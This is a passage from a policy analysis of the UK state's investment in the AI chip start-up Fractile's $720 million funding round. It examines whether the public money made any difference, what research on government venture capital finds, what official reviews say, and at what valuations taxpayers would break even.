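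Full factories can also prevent a designer from getting its chips made, without any political dispute. As capacity at TSMC tightened, even Google was considering Samsung for part of a future AI chip (Li, 2026, *Google weighs Samsung's role in next AI chip as TSMC capacity tightens*). Google is big enough to have that option, but Fractile, whose only reported private order is worth $250 million, would probably be among the last customers to get capacity.

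A longer-term worry is one that Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, raised in 2010: a country that stops manufacturing today's products also loses the experience it needs to make tomorrow's. Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* cites him and notes that the US share of chip manufacturing fell from 37% in 1990 to 8% in 2024. That decline didn't stop American companies from coming to dominate AI chip design over the same period. Grove's warning may apply more strongly to stacked memory, where the designer and the factory have to solve many problems together. If most of that work happens in Taiwan, much of the know-how could end up there.

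Britain's leverage will depend mainly on how hard Fractile's chips are to replace. The US can use Nvidia's chips as leverage because customers have struggled to find anything as good, and ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Fractile will have to compete with d-Matrix's Raptor and Nvidia's Groq-based chip. If Fractile's chips are only slightly better, a customer that lost access to them could buy from an American company instead, and Britain would have very little leverage even if Fractile were successful.

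## Was public money needed in this round?

Fractile could probably have completed its Series C without the British government. The two public investors seem to have supplied only 6% to 8% of the money, and private investors were willing to pay at least five times the May share price.

Economists use the word additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public money. Fractile's success alone would not show that the government's investment made a difference, because the company might have succeeded anyway.

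### What could the money have changed?

In August, Bloomberg's sources said Fractile was seeking about $600 million. It went on to raise $720 million. If the public investors put in £35 million to £45 million (about $47 million to $60 million), the others supplied at least $660 million, so Fractile would have beaten its August target without public money. That money could have made the round larger, but another investor might have bought the same shares.

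This conclusion depends on the estimate of what the state paid. In the unlikely case that Sovereign AI invested at least £200 million, as the Telegraph report relayed by Telecompaper implied, the other investors supplied at most about $453 million, and the state's money made the round much larger.

The investment might also help keep Fractile in Britain, but Fractile's £100 million pledge predates Sovereign AI, and neither side has disclosed a new one. Fast visas could matter more, if Fractile uses them, because hiring foreign engineers in London or Bristol would then be easier than opening another office abroad.

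Private investors may also take a company more seriously if officials have examined it. That probably didn't matter much here, because Fractile already had the backing of Founders Fund and a reported agreement with Anthropic, and had apparently sold all the shares in the round before the public announcement. Public investment could still help it attract customers, particularly other governments.

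Taxpayers now own a share of any profits. This benefits them if the state paid a fair price, but it isn't what economists call additional. If private investors would have bought the shares anyway, the state has only taken over some of their risk and possible gain.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund itself doesn't present money as its main attraction. On its website, it tells founders that "any serious VC can write a cheque" and promises to match private investors' terms and add the powers of the state.

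### Do British hardware companies lack patient capital?

The government's general case for investing is that hardware companies need patient capital, money from investors who can wait many years for a return. DSIT argued in the AI Hardware Plan that high upfront costs and long development cycles make these companies harder to finance than software companies. It identified two especially difficult stages: turning a proof of concept into a validated product, and going from early deployment to commercial scale. Many companies run out of money at these points, which investors call the "valley of death".

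This is plausible for chips. A chip start-up has to pay for years of engineering and a production run before it knows whether customers will buy its product, whereas a software start-up can show customers a rough version and improve it every week.

But Fractile is a poor example of the problem. In 2026 it was between a proof of concept and a validated product, yet it raised $940 million, nearly all of it apparently private. DSIT cited the £165 million Series B as a success story in the same plan, five months before the state bought shares.

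The argument fits Fractile's early years better. Public money, from the NATO Innovation Fund and ARIA, was a much larger part of its funding then, and private investors had far less reason to trust its technology.

National figures on the funding gap are less clear than either side of the argument suggests. The government measures the gap by comparing venture capital investment as a share of GDP in Britain and the United States. The American share was 30% higher in 2019–2021 but only 10% higher in 2022–2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *British Business Bank* (2025). The gap was wider in industries that depend on research. These figures cover companies at every stage, so a shortage in later rounds might not show up in them. The gap can also narrow when American investment falls, even if British investment doesn't rise.

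Beyond the Vote (2025) reports that the writer Will Hutton told MPs that British companies trying to grow needed another £10 billion to £15 billion of equity a year. He also said that 94% of start-ups and scale-ups are acquired before they reach maturity, about half of them by foreign companies, according to *Investing in the UK economy* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a Commons Business and Trade Committee report. These sales don't prove that the companies were short of money, because founders also sell when they get a good offer.

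When the committee's chair raised the lack of finance for growing companies, Lord Stockwood, then the investment minister, replied, "I genuinely do not see it that way," according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. Beyond the Vote's summary of the December 2025 session adds that he thought companies moved to the US for its larger market, not necessarily because they couldn't find finance. The committee rejected his view, citing extensive evidence from businesses.

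Both could be partly right, because a British company can raise plenty of money even when British investors supply little of it. Fractile did so, with most of its money coming from American investors. According to the committee's press release, *MPs call for radical overhaul of Britain's investment system* (Wired-Gov, 2026), Britain had £3 trillion in pension funds and at least £264 billion of unused investment capital. If the aim is for British savers to own more of companies like Fractile, persuading pension funds to invest would achieve far more than a public stake of about 1%.

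### What does research on state venture capital show?

The most relevant study, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 9% had some money from a government-backed investor. The economists counted a company as successful if it went public or another company bought it, unless they knew the price was less than investors had put in.

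Of the companies with only private venture capital, 15.3% had succeeded by the end of 2009, compared with 18.9% of those with some government-backed money. The economists then adjusted for country, industry, year and the experience of the investors, and found that the size of the government's share mattered:

| Government-backed share of the venture capital | Success compared with private money only |
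|---|---|
| less than a third | clearly better |
| one third to two thirds | about the same |
| more than two thirds, but not all | worse |
| all | about the same |

The economists tested whether the pattern arose simply because governments picked better companies. They used the amount of government-backed venture capital available in each country and year, which affects a company's chance of getting some but doesn't depend on how good that company is. The pattern remained, but they warned that this was not a true natural experiment and couldn't rule out governments being more active in some markets for reasons connected with success.

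This appears to support the Fractile deal, since the state's share is far below a third. The deal also avoids the study's worst result. Companies with mostly government-backed money did badly mainly when they had first raised money in "hot" markets, where private capital was plentiful, as it surely is for AI chip companies in 2026.

But small stakes helped only when the government supported privately run funds, for example with matching money or tax credits. Small stakes held by government-owned funds had no significant effect. Sovereign AI is a government-owned fund, and the British Business Bank acts as one when it buys shares directly. The Bank's older, indirect stake in Fractile through Kindred is closer to the kind that helped.

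Of the companies with government-backed money, 81% had received some of it in their first round of venture capital, so the study is more relevant to the NATO fund's seed investment than to shares bought at a $7 billion valuation. The economists also left out companies that had raised more than $1 billion, and Fractile has raised only slightly less than that.

The study's definition of success fits poorly with a policy of building British capability, because it would include Nvidia buying Fractile for $20 billion and moving the engineers to California.

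*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies with both government-backed and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors. Markets with more government-backed venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more money per company, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it. Brander, Du and Hellmann attributed the better results of companies with both kinds of investor largely to the extra investment. In their 2010 draft, however, the advantage remained after they controlled for the amount raised, so the reason for it is less certain than the advantage itself. If extra money is the reason, an addition of 6% to 8% probably did little for Fractile.

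An earlier Canadian study, Brander, Egan and Hellmann's *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (2008), found suggestive evidence that government-backed funds displaced private investors and gave companies less useful help.

### What have official reviews found?

In March 2026 the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the competition regulator, reviewed the government's plan to expand the British Business Bank. Its *Report on the proposed subsidy to the British Business Bank* (2026) was broadly positive, but the Unit asked the business department to explain in more detail how the Bank tests for additionality in each programme and to consider which private funds the Bank was most likely to displace.

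The department had cited two evaluations. One found that more than two thirds of the Bank's Start Up Loans would not have been available from mainstream lenders, which implies that up to a third of borrowers could have got the money elsewhere. The other covered Enterprise Capital Funds, the Bank's programme for early-stage equity, and found a significant positive effect on growth. Turnover at the companies the funds backed rose by 76% a year and employment by 46%. These growth rates alone don't measure the programme's contribution, because fund managers look for companies that are about to grow quickly. Both programmes are quite different from buying shares in a company worth billions.

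The Bank's direct investments are usually on the same terms as those of private investors, which helps show that it isn't giving a subsidy. But the more eager private investors are to buy the same shares, the harder it is to argue that the company needed the Bank. An investment can be needed without being a subsidy if private investors agree a fair price but can't fill the round. There is no sign of such a shortfall in Fractile's round.

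The Bank's own figures for the private money it attracts also need care. It says it supplied £1.3 billion of public money in 2025/26 and "crowded in" £4.3 billion of private capital, or about £3.30 for each public pound (British Business Bank, 2026). The same ratio for Fractile's round would be £11 to £14, based on the estimated public money, but most of those private investors would presumably have invested anyway.

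The National Audit Office's *Managing the government's financial investments* (2026) raised a different concern, that ministers have a reason to prefer buying shares in a company even when a grant would do more good. In 2024 the government changed its preferred measure of debt to one that subtracts the value of its investments. If it borrows £20 million to give a company a grant, this measure goes up by £20 million. If it borrows the same amount to buy shares, the measure doesn't go up unless the shares lose value.

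The government plans to spend £23.8 billion on loans and shares over the five years to 2029–30. The Treasury introduced rules to manage the risk, but the auditors found that some were not yet fully in place. It was also unclear how public bodies should weigh financial returns against policy aims. With Fractile, the government could therefore use success on either one to excuse failure on the other.

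### When would taxpayers break even?

Suppose Fractile either succeeds or becomes worthless. An investor breaks even on average if:

chance of success × value if it succeeds = value at the time of purchase

An investment at a $7 billion valuation with a 20% chance of success breaks even on average if a successful Fractile is worth $35 billion. Dilution and borrowing costs raise that figure. The table is based on later rounds shrinking the stake by a fifth and the state waiting seven years while borrowing at 5% a year.

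| Chance of success | Simple break-even value | With dilution | With dilution and seven years' interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $14 billion | $18 billion | $25 billion |
| 30% | $23 billion | $29 billion | $41 billion |
| 20% | $35 billion | $44 billion | $62 billion |
| 10% | $70 billion | $88 billion | $123 billion |
| 5% | $140 billion | $175 billion | $246 billion |

If Fractile has a 20% chance of succeeding, a successful Fractile would have to be worth slightly more than Cerebras was when it went public, at about $56 billion. This is possible in the current market, but it is a lot to expect of a company with no product on sale.

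The result also depends on how much investors would recover if Fractile fails. Graphcore still sold for a reported $600 million. If Fractile sold for the same amount, and all its investors held preferred shares of equal rank, they would recover about 61% of the roughly $980 million they had put in. The simple break-even value at a 20% chance of success would then fall from $35 billion to about $18 billion. With ordinary shares, it would fall only to about $33 billion. The type of shares the state bought, which the government has not disclosed, could therefore matter almost as much as the chance of success.

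Even if Fractile were a great success, the state's shares would bring in only a modest amount. If the state invested £40 million and Fractile became worth $70 billion, the shares would be worth about £320 million after the same dilution. A company of that size might make £1 billion a year in taxable British profit, which would bring in £250 million a year in corporation tax at the current 25% rate. The state would collect this tax without owning any shares, but only if Fractile kept its profits in Britain.

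The British Business Bank reports an adjusted rate of return across its investments of 7.6% for 2025/26 and 3.9% over five years. The five-year return is below the 5% borrowing cost assumed in the table, though it covers far more than direct investments in technology companies.

### Was it a good use of the money?

In a well-known 2009 book on government venture schemes, the economist Josh Lerner criticises officials who try to choose winners. The Fractile deal largely avoids that problem, because American investors chose the company and set the price. But the public money looks unnecessary for the same reason, so the government can't use those investors' enthusiasm to show both that it chose well and that its money was needed.

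The price is harder to defend. Sovereign AI launched in April, and Fractile sold shares in May at between a sixth and a fifth of the November price. With a 20% chance of success, an investor who bought in May would break even on average if a successful Fractile were worth about $6 billion to $7 billion, before dilution and interest, which is no more than its current valuation. But the fund was only a month old in May, and nobody had yet reported an agreement with Anthropic. Speaking for the Bank in the Cabinet Office announcement, Leandros Kalisperas argued that Fractile is at a critical stage. That doesn't justify the price, because the company had already found private investors willing to pay for production.

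Lerner also warned that governments often make venture schemes too small to matter or so large that they displace private money. Fractile's single round was bigger than Sovereign AI's original £500 million budget, so the fund can't make much difference to companies of this size with money alone. Its supporters can reply that it was never meant to finance them by itself, and that computing time, visas and public contracts are worth more than its investment. The Business and Trade Committee similarly urged ministers to use the government's £385 billion of purchasing power to bring in revenue for young companies. The case for public contracts supports the order for Fractile's chips more than the purchase of its shares.

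Younger companies might have used the money better. Sovereign AI's smallest investment is £1 million, so even £10 million for Fractile, about a third of everything it had raised by February 2026, could have paid for ten of them. The Bank can reply that it also supports younger companies through private funds. Its direct investments in the nine months to June 2026 also totalled more than in the previous four years combined, according to Bacudo (2026), in *British Business Bank boosts late-stage UK scale-up funding*. With about £2.5 billion to invest each year, the Bank can probably afford a stake in Fractile without turning many younger companies away. Sovereign AI has much less money, so each late investment leaves it fewer chances to invest in companies like Fractile while their shares are still cheap.
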